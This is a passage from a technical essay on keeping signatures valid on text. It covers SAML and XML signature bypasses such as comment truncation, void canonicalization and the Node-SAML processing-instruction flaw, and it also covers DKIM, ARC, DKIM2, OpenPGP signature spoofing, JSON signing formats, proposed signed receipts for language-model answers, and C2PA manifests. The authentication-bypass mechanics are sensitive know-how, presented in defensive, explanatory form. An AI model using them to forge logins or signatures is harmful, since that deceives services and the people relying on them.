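The attack could also work on SignedInfo. If an identity provider signs an empty string, an attacker can reuse the signature on any document whose SignedInfo comes out empty. PortSwigger suggests a provider could do this by accident when it signs an error message that quotes part of a malformed request.

The attacker can use any document signed with the identity provider's key, and many large providers publish one. The attacker therefore doesn't need a signed assertion, which PortSwigger considers hard to get and most services accept only once.

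PortSwigger demonstrated the bypass on GitLab Enterprise Edition 17.8.4. It lists ruby-saml 1.12.4 and two PHP libraries, php-saml and xmlseclibs, as vulnerable to void canonicalization, but not XMLSec or Shibboleth's xmlsectool. It calls for substantially restructuring the SAML libraries, even if this breaks compatibility with existing software.

### A deviation from the standard in Node-SAML

Node-SAML, a library for JavaScript services, checked signatures with one package, xml-crypto, and read the user's name with another, xml2js. Trojanowska-Korepta (2026), in *CVE-2025-54419*, shows how mistakes in combining the two let a user delete any characters from their own signed name. ahacker1 again made the original discovery.

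The attack uses a processing instruction, which canonicalization should preserve as a separate item, but xml-crypto merged its contents into the surrounding text. An attacker could register the name malice and, after logging in, move the m into a processing instruction. xml-crypto would still read the text as malice, so the hash would match and the signature would verify, but xml2js would drop the instruction and return alice. The comment flaw could only remove letters from the end of a name, while this one could remove them from anywhere in it.

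Neither package would have caused the problem alone. With correct canonicalization, the processing instruction would have changed the hash and invalidated the signature. If Node-SAML had taken the name from the text that xml-crypto verified, it would have read "malice". By itself, the mistake in xml-crypto could only cause a false rejection. If an identity provider put a processing instruction into an assertion before signing it, xml-crypto would compute a different hash and reject a genuine document. Trojanowska-Korepta says that no real provider does this.

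The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2025-54419* (2025) on July 28, 2025. Node-SAML 5.1.0 fixes the flaw by reading assertions only from verified content. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, the maintainers expected this to block future variants too. This was reasonable, because the fix works however Node-SAML and xml-crypto may disagree about the original document. As of August 2026, xml-crypto still departed from the standard. GitLab lists all versions of passport-saml, an older package, up to 3.2.4 as affected and lists no fix.

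### Coding errors or a faulty standard

There is a good case that programmers are to blame. Boyer's rules require software to report an error where Nokogiri returned an empty string, and require canonicalization to keep the processing instructions that xml-crypto merged into the text. According to GitHub, ruby-saml only needed to read one value from a different place. CERT/CC's notice also lists 16 of 26 vendors, including Microsoft and Google, as not affected by the comment flaw. That count is slightly too high because it includes Okta, which told CERT/CC that it had patched its software after hearing of the flaw.

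Following the standard's advice to work on the signed data would also have prevented the comment and Node-SAML flaws. Red Hat describes the Node-SAML flaw as a classic mismatch between the part the library verified and the part it used. The library's signature check returned only true or false, although Somorovsky and colleagues had shown the risk of this design thirteen years earlier.

The comment flaw is hard to explain as a coding error, because each program behaved defensibly even when the login went to the wrong person. The standard created the flaw by removing comments from the signed text but leaving them in the text applications read. Identity providers could hardly have fixed this themselves, given how XML Signature treats references by ID. Okta's *A Breakdown of the New SAML Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2018) discusses requiring a form of canonicalization that leaves documents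 unmodified, but says this would be hard to enforce across vendors.

The standard probably also contributed to the ruby-saml flaws. GitHub suspects that the developers added Nokogiri, the second parser, because REXML couldn't canonicalize XML. The signature also covers the assertion only indirectly, so a library has to connect two checks that can each pass alone. Then it has to remove the signature from inside the assertion before hashing the rest. GitHub concluded that following the specifications doesn't help developers build secure software, and that it's probably best to disregard them.

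That goes too far, since following Boyer's rules on errors would have stopped void canonicalization. Still, the standard deserves much of the blame. It only recommends using the signed data, and Bartel and colleagues allow applications to work on the original document if they are "extremely careful". Developers of ruby-saml had to fix the signature check or the reading of names in 2018, 2024 and 2025, each time for a different reason. A careful programmer can avoid any one of these mistakes, but the format allows so many that developers will keep writing vulnerable software.

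### How this could happen in other formats

None of this depends on XML in particular. It can happen wherever one program checks a text and another reads it, and the checker normalizes the text before hashing. If $C$ is the normalizing rule and $R(m)$ is what the application or reader takes from the text $m$, then the rule is safe only if

$$C(m) = C(m') \implies R(m) = R(m')$$

for any two texts $m$ and $m'$. In other words, anything the hash ignores must make no difference to the reader. The comment flaw broke this condition because the hash ignored comments and the application didn't. Under void canonicalization, every document that triggered the error had the same $C(m)$, namely nothing, so the hash ignored the entire assertion.

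The condition holds automatically if the application works only from $C(m)$. With void canonicalization, such an application would have found no user name and could not have logged anyone in. But this wouldn't have protected ruby-saml against its earlier flaw, where the library hashed the forged assertion itself but did not establish that the key had signed that hash. A checker therefore has to establish that the key signed the hash, and then return the text that produced it.

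Signed answers from a chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose a checker removes Markdown formatting before hashing, so that an answer still verifies after someone copies it out of a chat window. Many websites support Markdown strikethrough, so someone could cross out the word "not" in a signed warning. The signature would remain valid, but readers would see the opposite advice. Invisible characters cause a similar problem if a checker skips them and another program acts on them. The checker could display the stripped text itself, but readers would then lose the answer's headings, lists and emphasis.

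## Signed email that is forwarded and altered on the way

Email has been the longest test of signatures on ordinary prose. Mail servers have signed messages in a standard way since 2007, and many of these messages pass through forwarding services and mailing lists that add footers, label subject lines or re-encode the text. These changes rarely bother readers, but they can invalidate the signature. Engineers first tried to make signatures ignore some of the changes. More recently, they have tried to record each change so that the recipient can undo it.

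### What DKIM signs

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a mail server sign outgoing messages for a domain such as example.com. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) sets out the current standard. The signature sits in a header field, alongside From and Subject, so it doesn't clutter the message. The recipient's mail server usually checks the signature, using a public key that the domain publishes in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, so DKIM needs no certificates.

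The signing server hashes the body, puts that hash into the signature field and then signs the headers:

$$d = H\big(C_b(\text{body})\big), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(C_h(\text{listed headers}),\; C_h(F))\big)$$

Here $C_b$ and $C_h$ are the canonicalization rules for the body and the headers. The signature field $F$ contains $d$ and the list of signed headers, with the space for $\sigma$ left empty.

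The list of signed headers can include headers that the message doesn't have. If the signer lists From twice for a message with one From line, the signature fails if someone adds a second. This prevents a trick much like signature wrapping, in which an attacker adds a false From line above the real one because some mail programs show only the first.

A valid DKIM signature shows that the signing domain's owner accepts some responsibility for the message. It doesn't show who wrote the message, and the signing domain need not match the one in the From address. Crocker and his co-editors also say that DKIM isn't meant for archiving. Domain owners regularly replace their keys and remove the old ones from the DNS, so recipients can no longer look up the key for an old message. A company that signed chatbot answers would have to keep its old public keys available, since people may dispute a text's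 origin years later.

### Two rules for spaces and blank lines

DKIM has two canonicalization rules, "simple" and "relaxed", and the signer can choose a different one for the headers and the body. For the body, the simple rule ignores only empty lines at the end. The relaxed rule also ignores spaces and tabs at the end of each line, and reduces any other run of them to one space. In this three-line message, each dot stands for a space:

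| Line | As sent | Simple | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Dinner··is·at·eight.·` | `Dinner··is·at·eight.·` | `Dinner·is·at·eight.` |
| 2 | `···Bring·some·bread.` | `···Bring·some·bread.` | `·Bring·some·bread.` |
| 3 | (empty) | (ignored) | (ignored) |

If a server on the way removes the extra space after "Dinner", the signature stays valid under the relaxed rule but not under the simple one. Rewrapping the body breaks the signature under both rules, because both keep the line breaks. Changing an apostrophe also breaks it under both. The signer hashes the body after encoding it for transport, so a server can break the signature by switching to another encoding of the same text.

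The relaxed rule lets attackers do very little. Crocker and colleagues mention "extremely crude" attacks that convey a message through the spacing between words, as in a picture made of typed characters. Python code is a more practical worry, because the rule reduces both a four-space and an eight-space indent to a single space.

### Footers and the body-length tag

Many mailing lists make larger changes, adding a tag such as "[Club]" before the subject and a footer with instructions for leaving the list. The new subject changes the header hash and the footer changes the body hash, so either one breaks the signature under both rules.

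Broken signatures did little damage at first, because DKIM doesn't require a server to reject mail when a signature fails. They became more serious with DMARC, which lets a domain's owner request how other servers treat unauthenticated mail. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, explain how legitimate mail can fail DMARC. A message passes if either DKIM or a second check, SPF, succeeds for the author's domain. SPF compares the sending server with a list that the domain publishes, so it fails when an outside service forwards the message. If a mailing list's footer has also broken the DKIM signature, the message fails DMARC.

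DKIM has an optional feature for footers, the body-length tag. The signer states a number $\ell$, and the hash covers only the first $\ell$ bytes of the canonical body:

$$d = H\big(\text{first } \ell \text{ bytes of } C_b(\text{body})\big).$$

Anything a mailing list adds after that point doesn't change $d$, but the tag doesn't help if the list changes a signed subject line or puts its notice at the top.

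The tag also lets an attacker add text. Crocker and colleagues warn that the addition can "completely replace the original content in the end recipient's eyes". An email body can have several parts and contain HTML, which mail programs often interpret loosely. By changing the structure of the message, an attacker can make the program display the added text and hide the signed text. The server then verifies the signed text even though the reader sees only the unverified addition.

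This is the closest parallel in ordinary prose to wrapping in XML. A server could delete everything beyond the signed length, but that would also delete the footer the tag was meant to allow. The 2007 version of the standard, Allman's *DKIM Signatures*, already had a section on misuse of the tag. The 2011 version advises signers to be extremely wary of it and suggests that recipients may want to ignore signatures that use it.

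### ARC

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an experimental system in which a mailing list or forwarding service checked a message on arrival, recorded the result and signed the record. If the list then broke the author's signature, the next server could still see from the record that the signature had been valid on arrival. Each intermediary could add its own record, forming a chain.

ARC recorded who had handled the message but not what they had changed, so even with a valid chain, a recipient could not tell whether the mailing list had added a footer or rewritten the message. The recipient also had to trust the list's report of what had arrived, because the chain showed only that the list had made the report.

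The system therefore depended on knowing which intermediaries were honest. According to Adams and Levine, in ten years nobody built a reputation system for intermediaries that worked across the internet. Recipients instead kept lists of intermediaries they trusted, which worked between known partners but could not cover the huge and changing number of forwarding services. The lists also gave attackers a reason to route mail through a trusted but careless intermediary. ARC was most useful within a single organization, where the operator already controlled all the servers.

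In a draft published in April 2026 and revised in October, Adams and Levine ask the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to end the ARC experiment and classify ARC as "Historic". However, CaptainDNS (2026), which offers tools for checking email settings, reports that Gmail, Microsoft 365 and Apple's iCloud still rely on ARC for some mail.

### DKIM2 and reversible changes

The IETF is working on a successor to DKIM that records the changes themselves. The draft by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, requires an intermediary that alters a message to attach a "recipe" for restoring the earlier version. Suppose a mailing list changes a message like this:

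```
As the author sent it          As the list sends it on

Subject: Dinner on Friday      Subject: [Club] Dinner on Friday

1  Dinner is at eight.         1  Dinner is at eight.
2  Bring some bread.           2  Bring some bread.
                               3  ----
                               4  To leave the Club list, write to us.
```

The list would attach this recipe, written in JSON:

```
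{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Dinner on Friday"]}]},
 "b": [{"c": [1, 2]}]}
```

The first line restores the old subject. The second line copies lines 1 and 2 of the body, leaving out the footer. The mailing list also records hashes of the new version and signs the whole record.

The recipient's server works backward. Call the message that arrives $m_n$ and the original $m_1$. If $r_i$ is the recipe for undoing change $i$ and $h_i$ stands for the recorded hashes of version $i$, the server computes

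$$m_{i-1} = r_i(m_i)$$

until it reaches the original, and checks that $H(m_i) = h_i$ for every version. It also checks all the signatures. An intermediary can't pass off its own words as part of the original, because the restored text has to match the hashes that the author's domain signed.

Because DKIM2 records changes to the message, it can be stricter about everything else. It uses only the simple rule for the body and has no body-length tag. The first signature must also come from a domain that matches the From address.

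DKIM2 still lets an intermediary add anything, as long as it declares the addition. Clayton and colleagues say that a pass doesn't mean the declared changes are harmless. A dishonest mailing list could append a paragraph contradicting the author, and the message would pass. This is safer than the body-length tag because the record shows what the list added and which domain signed the addition. But the reader benefits only if the mail program displays this information or the server acts on it.

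Some changes are too large to record conveniently, such as when a company's security gateway rewrites parts of a message. The draft allows the gateway to mark the earlier body as unrecoverable, but the message then no longer counts as fully verified. The next server may still accept it if its operator has an agreement with the gateway's operator.

The draft also deals with replay, which DKIM does not prevent. A spammer can send one message through a large mail provider, get a valid signature and resend it to millions of people. Mail servers exchange the actual delivery addresses separately from the message, and a DKIM signature doesn't cover them. DKIM2 signs these addresses at each step, so a recipient can tell when a message has gone somewhere the signer didn't send it. This would be harder for a model provider, because its users legitimately pass answers on to people the provider knows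 nothing about.

DKIM2 is not yet a standard, and the IETF group may still change version 09 of the draft, dated November 1, 2026. According to CaptainDNS's guide *DKIM2* (2025, updated July 2026), the group had planned to submit its documents for approval by the end of 2025. The guide also describes a test on July 4, 2026, in which three independent programs signed, verified and restored each other's messages. Every combination worked once the testers turned off the folding of long header lines. With folding on, two programs mishandled whitespace. One rejected signatures that contained spaces, and the other split header lines incorrectly.

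Recipes suit mailing lists because the software that changes a message can also record the change. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into Word and corrects a spelling leaves no recipe. Recipes are also awkward for shortened text, because they have to contain whatever the intermediary removed. A person quoting two sentences out of ten would have to include the other eight in the recipe, which would disclose any that were private, so signatures for excerpts need a different construction.

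### Signatures that readers see

DKIM works between servers, and most people never look at the result. With OpenPGP and S/MIME, the two main standards for personally signing email, the author signs the message and the recipient's mail program shows whether the signature is valid.

OpenPGP's cleartext signature format keeps signed text readable without special software. A marker line comes first, then the text, then the signature as a block of letters and digits. People can paste the whole thing into a web page or another email. A signed chatbot answer that is copied and pasted could look much the same.

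Under the OpenPGP standard, RFC 9580, a signature remains valid if line endings change or if spaces and tabs at the end of a line are added or removed. The signing program adds a hyphen and a space before any line that starts with a hyphen, so that the line isn't mistaken for a marker, and leaves the added characters out of the hash. The hash covers all other spaces and all line breaks within the text, so the signature fails if an email program rewraps a paragraph.

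These rules work poorly with Markdown. Each item in a hyphenated list would appear with two hyphens until a program removed the extra one. Two spaces at the end of a line force a line break in Markdown, so someone could add or remove such breaks in a signed answer without invalidating the signature, though this would hardly matter in ordinary prose.

The way mail programs display the result of a signature check has caused more trouble than whitespace has. Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019), in *Johnny, you are fired!*, tried to make mail programs show a valid signature on a message that the supposed signer had never signed. According to Brinkmann's announcement (2019), *Spoofing OpenPGP and S/MIME Signatures in Emails (multiple clients)*, they succeeded in 70% of the programs they tested, including Thunderbird, Apple Mail with the GPGTools add-on and K-9 Mail for Android.

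None of the attacks broke the cryptography. *Johnny, you are fired!* describes several ways around it:

- An email can contain signed and unsigned parts. In what the study calls MIME wrapping, the attacker exploits the way a mail program handles such a mixture, so that unsigned text appears to have a valid signature.
- A signature can be valid but belong to someone other than the apparent sender. Some programs didn't connect the two reliably.
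- Many mail programs leave verification to GnuPG, the most widely used OpenPGP software, and read its report. GnuPG could mix its own status messages with data from the email, which allowed an attacker to imitate a successful verification.

PortSwigger's *Just S/MIME and wave* (2019) quotes the team's conclusion that most mail programs "do not withstand a rigorous security analysis". The 70% figure applies to the versions available in 2019 and can't be used as an estimate for today's programs. But it shows how often independent developers made such mistakes, even though OpenPGP and S/MIME had existed for years and their users cared about security.

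### The GnuPG disclosures of December 2025

At a hacker conference in December 2025, the researchers Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter presented 14 flaws in OpenPGP and related software. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Responses to gpg.fail* that 11 of them affected GnuPG. Several concerned cleartext signatures.

A flaw in GnuPG let an attacker add text after the signed text without invalidating the signature. BellSoft's *CVE-2025-68972* (2025) lists versions up to 2.4.8 as affected. GnuPG used a control character to mark long lines that it had cut short. If a line in the author's text already ended with that character, GnuPG could treat it as this marker, and the hash no longer covered the whole document. The effect is similar to that of DKIM's body-length tag, but the GnuPG signer never agreed to leave anything unsigned.

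The attack works only if the signed message already contains the unusual character in the right place, and GnuPG prints a warning about the document's format while reporting success. A person at a command line might notice the warning, but a program that checks only for the success message would not act on it.

Another flaw involved the rule about hyphens. GnuPG has an option to turn the rule off, and GCVE's *gpg.fail* (2026) lists a forgery of cleartext signatures that uses this option. The researchers also criticized the OpenPGP standard, saying its cleartext format could be confused with other formats. Some fixes had appeared by late December, but a poster on the oss-sec mailing list noted that it was still unclear which code changes fixed which flaws, or whether the fixes were complete.

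The same disclosure included a problem similar to one from 2019. Another post to the oss-sec mailing list gives its title as "GnuPG Output Fails To Distinguish Signature Verification Success From Message Content". Software that checks chatbot answers could easily repeat this mistake. If it printed "signed by the provider" in the same window and style as the answer, a user could ask the chatbot to write those words.

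## Signed receipts for the exact output of a model

XML Signature and DKIM are designed to keep a signature valid when other people change the document. A provider could instead sign the exact bytes of an answer and give the user a copy of those bytes with the signature. If someone later altered the text on a web page, the signature would still match the saved copy, so it would work like a receipt. In 2026, two engineers proposed receipts of this kind for language models.

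### Formats that sign exact bytes

Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, define a format that can sign any sequence of bytes. The signer takes the content $m$ and a short header $h$, which names the signing algorithm, and converts both to base64url, an encoding that uses only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. The signature covers the two encoded strings, joined by a period:

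$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(B(h) \,\|\, \text{“.”} \,\|\, B(m)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the encoding and $\|$ joins strings. The word "It's" becomes `SXQncw`, or `SXTigJlz` if the apostrophe is curly. Programs that tidy up text usually leave a string like `SXQncw` unchanged, so the recipient can decode it to get the signed bytes back. However, people can't read the encoded content, and it takes up a third more space. *JSON Web Signature (JWS) Unencoded Payload Option* (Jones, 2016) later allowed signers to skip the encoding, mainly for content that is large or sent separately from the signature.

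The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) comes from software signing. An envelope contains the content, a label for its type and the signatures. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of a project for signing software, the signature covers a string that also states the length of the label and of the content. For a short answer in plain text, the string would be:

```
DSSEv1 10 text/plain 48 It's fine to freeze soup, but don't refreeze it.
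```

The lengths show where each part ends. Without them, two different requests can have the same signature, as Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) explains. The first version of Amazon's request signing joined all names and values with nothing between them. In Latacora's invented example, a request to create a widget named "iddqdUnsafetrue" has the same signature as a request for one named "iddqd" with the setting Unsafe switched to true. Later versions of Amazon's scheme fixed this.

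The type label prevents a checker from mistaking one kind of signed data for another, as the OneLogin toolkits did when they accepted anything the identity provider had signed. One DSSE library, @sigstore/core, failed to protect the label. OSV's *GHSA-jfc7-64v2-mr8c* (2026) explains that the library used the wrong character encoding when it converted the label to bytes. Different labels could therefore produce the same bytes, so an attacker could change the label after signing without invalidating the signature. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48758* gives 3.2.1 as the fixed version.

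### The argument over canonical JSON

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman in 2020 as RFC 8785, argues for canonicalizing JSON before signing it. The signed object remains readable JSON, which makes it easier to log and inspect. The scheme removes spaces between items, sorts fields by name and writes numbers the way JavaScript does. For example, `{"b": 4.50, "a": "It's"}` becomes `{"a":"It's","b":4.5}`. Rundgren and his co-authors expect fewer problems than XML had, because JSON has no namespaces or default values.

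Latacora, a security consultancy, calls canonicalization a "quagnet", a blend of quagmire and vulnerability magnet. Its main example is the SAML comment flaw that Ludwig described. The firm recommends signing the exact bytes and attaching the signature outside the message. Latacora says it rarely matters in practice that two messages with the same meaning then have different signatures, which is the usual objection. Amazon's current scheme, for instance, signs the raw bytes of the request body.

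Sometimes the signature has to go inside the JSON object, because other programs need to read the object on the way. Latacora suggests also including the exact string that was signed and checking that it matches the rest of the object. Including the string roughly doubles the size of the message.

Latacora discusses HMAC, in which the sender and recipient share one secret key, so outsiders can't verify the messages. But the argument about bytes applies equally to public-key signatures. The developers of in-toto, a framework for recording how software was built, reached the same conclusion. Krishna's *in-toto* describes a project to replace the framework's old signature format with DSSE because canonicalization "should be avoided for security reasons".

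Signing the exact bytes is the better choice for chatbot answers, because JCS wouldn't help with the changes that people make to text. It doesn't alter the text inside JSON strings, even to normalize Unicode, so changing a straight apostrophe to a curly one breaks the signature either way.

### Two proposals for model output

*The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) and *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) are Internet-Drafts that propose signed receipts. Both are individual submissions, which anyone can post, and the IETF has not adopted either as a standard. The Crovia draft dates from May and expired in early November, while the AIRP draft dates from August and runs until February 2027.

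| Information | Crovia Seal | AIRP Provenance Seal |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Name and public key | Name, register entry and key label |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Name |
| Prompt | Hash and length | Hash of the whole request |
| Answer | Hash and length | Signature covers the bytes themselves |
| Time | Time of issue | Time of signing |
| Protection against reuse | Random ID and serial number | Random value chosen by the client |

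A Crovia receipt is a JSON object. The issuer canonicalizes the receipt but hashes the answer exactly as it is. The canonical form is stricter than JCS and forbids fractions, so a setting such as 0.7 has to be stored as text. The signature covers

$$P(S) = \text{“CROVIA-SEAL-v1”} \,\|\, \text{newline} \,\|\, C(S'),$$

where $S'$ is the receipt without its signatures and $C$ is the canonical form. The fixed prefix prevents anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. To check a receipt, the recipient:

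1. rejects it if it contains an unknown field or version,
2. rebuilds $P(S)$ and verifies the signature with the issuer's public key,
3. verifies the signatures of any witnesses, who are optional co-signers,
4. hashes the saved answer and compares the result with the hash in the receipt.

None of this requires an internet connection. But the recipient has to know from another source that the public key belongs to the issuer.

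Each receipt also contains the hash of the issuer's previous one, which makes it harder to insert or remove receipts later. Linking receipts this way would be awkward for a large provider, because servers answering thousands of people at once would have to put all their receipts in a single order. The serial numbers would also reveal roughly how many answers the provider issues.

The draft's signing procedure leaves out the field that names the algorithm, but its security section says the signature covers that field. Programs that followed different parts of the draft would reject each other's receipts.

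The AIRP seal follows DKIM more closely. The signature covers a list of fields, then an empty line and the answer:

```
airp-seal/v1
register-entry:provider.example
selector:key1
alg:ed25519
model:example-model-2026-08-01
provider:Example AI
exchange-id:(random value from the client)
request-digest:sha-256=(hash of the request)
signed-at:2026-08-07T12:00:00Z
content-length:48

It's fine to freeze soup, but don't refreeze it.
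```

Flores forbids checkers from normalizing spaces, line endings or Unicode in the answer. He also keeps the seal out of the JSON response, because checkers would otherwise have to remove it and agree on what remains, which would be a form of canonicalization.

If the provider sends the answer piece by piece, as chatbots usually do, it first sends a preliminary seal that does not cover the text, so that the client can reject a wrong provider or model before showing anything. At the end, it joins the pieces and signs the result. If the provider sends the answer all at once, the seal covers the entire response, including the JSON around the text, so the user has to save the whole response to keep the proof.

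The client checks a seal in this order:

1. It looks up the provider it meant to contact in a signed public register of providers and their keys.
2. It rejects the response if the register has revoked that provider, or if the seal is missing although the provider has promised to seal everything.
3. It checks that the seal is no more than five minutes old on arrival and repeats the random value the client sent.
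4. It finds the public key in the register and verifies the signature.
5. It checks that the register lists the named provider and model.
6. It compares the server's address and the hash of the request, and reports any differences.

In the first step, the client must ignore the register entry named in the seal. Otherwise another registered company could answer with its own valid seal. Flores writes that "a signed object that selects its own validating authority proves only self-consistency". The client doesn't reject a response because of differences in the last step, since companies often send requests through software that legitimately adds instructions. The user still learns that the model answered a different request from the one they sent.

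Neither proposal can prove that the named model produced the output. A provider could run a cheap model and sign a receipt naming an expensive one. Flores argues that the customer would at least have lasting evidence of the lie.

But that evidence can lose its value if a provider declares an old key compromised, because every seal made with that key then becomes invalid. Outsiders can't tell whether the key was really stolen or the provider is making an excuse. Flores therefore recommends saving the result of the check together with the register used at the time.

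### Why providers don't sign their answers

Flores knows of no provider that signs its responses. His open-source software can check seals, but it has only a mock provider to test against, and nobody runs the public register.

Many customers reach models through a reseller, which could substitute a cheaper model and charge for the one they chose. A signed receipt could help customers detect this. It could also provide independent evidence, which neither side has now, when a customer and a provider disagree about what the model wrote. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab wrote in 2023 that a signed record could also show whether a safeguard had replaced the model's original response.

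The cost of signing itself is a weak objection. According to Flores, a provider would compute one signature when the answer is complete and send one extra message, without delaying the text. The other objections are harder to dismiss:

- The Harvard lab warned that detailed records could preserve and reveal too much of what users submitted. Hashing the prompt helps only if the prompt is hard to guess, because anyone who suspects a particular short question can hash it and compare.
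- A signature would make it difficult for a provider to deny having issued a harmful answer. This would help an injured user in court, which gives the provider a reason not to sign.
- Demand is probably low, because the person who asked the question already knows where the answer came from. The proof mainly benefits later readers, who aren't paying the provider.

In August 2024, OpenAI said it was investigating signed metadata for text. It argued that signatures produce no false positives, while even an accurate watermark would wrongly flag many texts if applied widely enough. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help when the metadata is missing. Two years later, Flores found no provider that signed its responses.

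### A signed answer on a web page

Suppose a user receives the answer about soup, along with a valid signature, and pastes the answer into a blog. The blog's software turns both apostrophes into curly ones, which lengthens the text from 48 bytes to 52. The signature then fails when checked against the blog post.

The blogger can still offer the original answer and its seal as a download. A reader can then verify the seal on the original and compare the original with the post, by eye or with a program that highlights differences. The reader will find two changed apostrophes and can decide they don't matter. If the blogger had also changed "don't" to "do", the comparison would show that too.

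This method works after any amount of editing, and even for excerpts and translations, because the signature is checked against the exact original and a person judges the changes. But the reader needs that original. Copying from a chat window usually loses the Markdown, so the provider would have to supply the signed version separately. The Harvard lab suggested a download button. Another solution, from the C2PA standard for signed provenance records, is to hide the record in the text itself.

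The comparison is also easy to skip. If a blog showed a "verified" badge beside the altered text because the original file had passed, readers would trust words that nobody had signed, much as applications did in XML wrapping attacks. OSV's *GHSA-mhg6-2q2v-9h2c* (2026) describes a similar flaw in sigstore-ruby, a library for checking signed software. The library reported success even when a file didn't match the hash in the signed statement about it.

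A valid receipt can mislead readers even if nobody alters the answer, because a user can ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence and get a genuine signature on it. The hash of the request lets readers check which prompt led to the answer, but only if the user discloses the exact request, including any earlier conversation sent with it.

### Provider logs

A provider can also keep the receipts itself by storing every answer, or a hash of every answer, and letting people look up a text they have found. Users then don't have to save anything, and the method works for plain text copied from anywhere. The Harvard lab's proposal for a shared database of hashes would have extended this to several providers.

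To find altered copies, such as the soup answer with its curly apostrophes, the provider has to store the text or an approximate fingerprint of it and decide how similar a match must be. It could display the stored original so readers can spot changes, but that might show a private conversation to a stranger.

Privacy is the most serious problem with logs. The provider has to keep a record of what it told each user for as long as anyone might want to check, and deleting the record makes the check impossible. Even a service that only answers yes or no can leak information, because someone can guess what a chatbot told another person and use the service to test the guess. People who use the service also reveal which texts they are investigating.

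With a log, the public has to trust the provider to say whether it issued a text. The provider could delete an embarrassing record and deny issuing the text, but a user with a signed receipt could prove otherwise. Signing the log entries would help only if users or an independent party kept copies.

### A signature in the model's probabilities

Language models also produce a kind of signature without any effort by the provider. Before choosing each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, often around 100,000 of them. The scores determine the tokens' probabilities, and some providers have shown customers the logarithms of these probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that these logarithms can identify the model.

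The reason is geometric. Near the end of its calculation, a typical model scales a list of $d$ numbers to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The final layer then turns the list into scores:

$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta), \qquad \lVert \hat{x} \rVert = 1.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the scaled list, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item. $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed after training, and they stretch, shift and rotate the sphere into an ellipsoid whose shape differs from model to model. Someone who knows these values can check an output by reversing the calculation and testing whether the resulting list has length 1.

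In tests on four open models, the model that produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished one model's final version from the version saved just before it.

To forge such an output by any known method, an attacker has to work out the ellipsoid from many samples. At prices from September 2025, the samples would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimate that fitting the larger ellipsoid would then take thousands of years, although this is a rough extrapolation from small cases. They have no proof that a faster method is impossible.

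The signature protects each step separately, so an attacker can collect genuine outputs and arrange them to make their most likely tokens spell a new sentence. Every step passes the check, although the model never wrote the sentence. The weakness is similar to the one in Hill's example of swapped prices. A database of everything the provider had issued would expose the forgery, but might cost too much to maintain. The other suggested defense uses a second model to estimate what text came before each set of probabilities and to look for inconsistencies.

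The method doesn't work on pasted text, because the check needs the probabilities of thousands of tokens at each step and the text records only the token the model chose. Users usually couldn't save the probabilities themselves, because in 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to them, and only for a few models. The checker also needs secret values from the model, so the public would have to rely on the provider or a trusted third party to run the check.

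*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reduces what the provider has to reveal to the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. The paper proves that building another model with the same set of possible rankings is computationally hard. Whether someone could forge a single ranking remains an open question. The checker still needs a long ranking. In one test, distinguishing Olmo 3 8B, an open model, from its instruction-trained version took the top 2,481 tokens. Pasted text reveals at most the top token at each step, and many models can produce the same token.

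## C2PA manifests hidden in plain text

A signed receipt only helps readers who have it, and it is easily separated from its text. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that develops a standard for signed provenance records, tries to avoid this by putting the record inside the content. Its standard dates from 2021 and is typically used to put a signed record inside a photograph's image file. Word documents and e-books can also carry signed records because their file formats have room for extra data.

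Plain text has no separate place to store a manifest, since every character in the file is part of the text. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification (C2PA, 2026) introduced a workaround that encodes the manifest as characters that screens don't display.

### What a manifest contains

C2PA calls the record a manifest, or a Content Credential when addressing the general public. It has three main parts:

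- Assertions are separate statements about the content, such as which software created it and what changes the software made. One of them contains a hash of the content.
- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

The private key therefore signs the content indirectly, through two layers of hashes:

$$h = H(\text{content}), \qquad a_i = H(\text{assertion } i), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}(\text{claim listing every } a_i),$$

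where one of the assertions contains $h$. C2PA calls this exact link between manifest and content a hard binding.

The signer's certificate normally identifies a device or program rather than a person. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue these certificates. The claim separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those it only collected, such as details a person typed in. A chatbot provider could therefore vouch that its model generated a text and include the user's description of the text without vouching for that description.

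A manifest can include a time-stamp from an independent service. The signature can then still be verified after the certificate expires, which avoids DKIM's problem with old keys. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or is revoked by its issuer.

C2PA's principles limit the standard to checking that assertions are well formed, belong to the content and haven't been altered, so it doesn't check whether they are true.

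### Three places to put a manifest

Version 2.4 of the specification has a separate method for each of three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in HTML | A script element containing the manifest, or a link element with its address | A.7 |
| Unstructured text, such as a chatbot answer | A run of invisible characters | A.8 |
| Structured text, such as source code | A marked block in a comment or front matter | A.9 |

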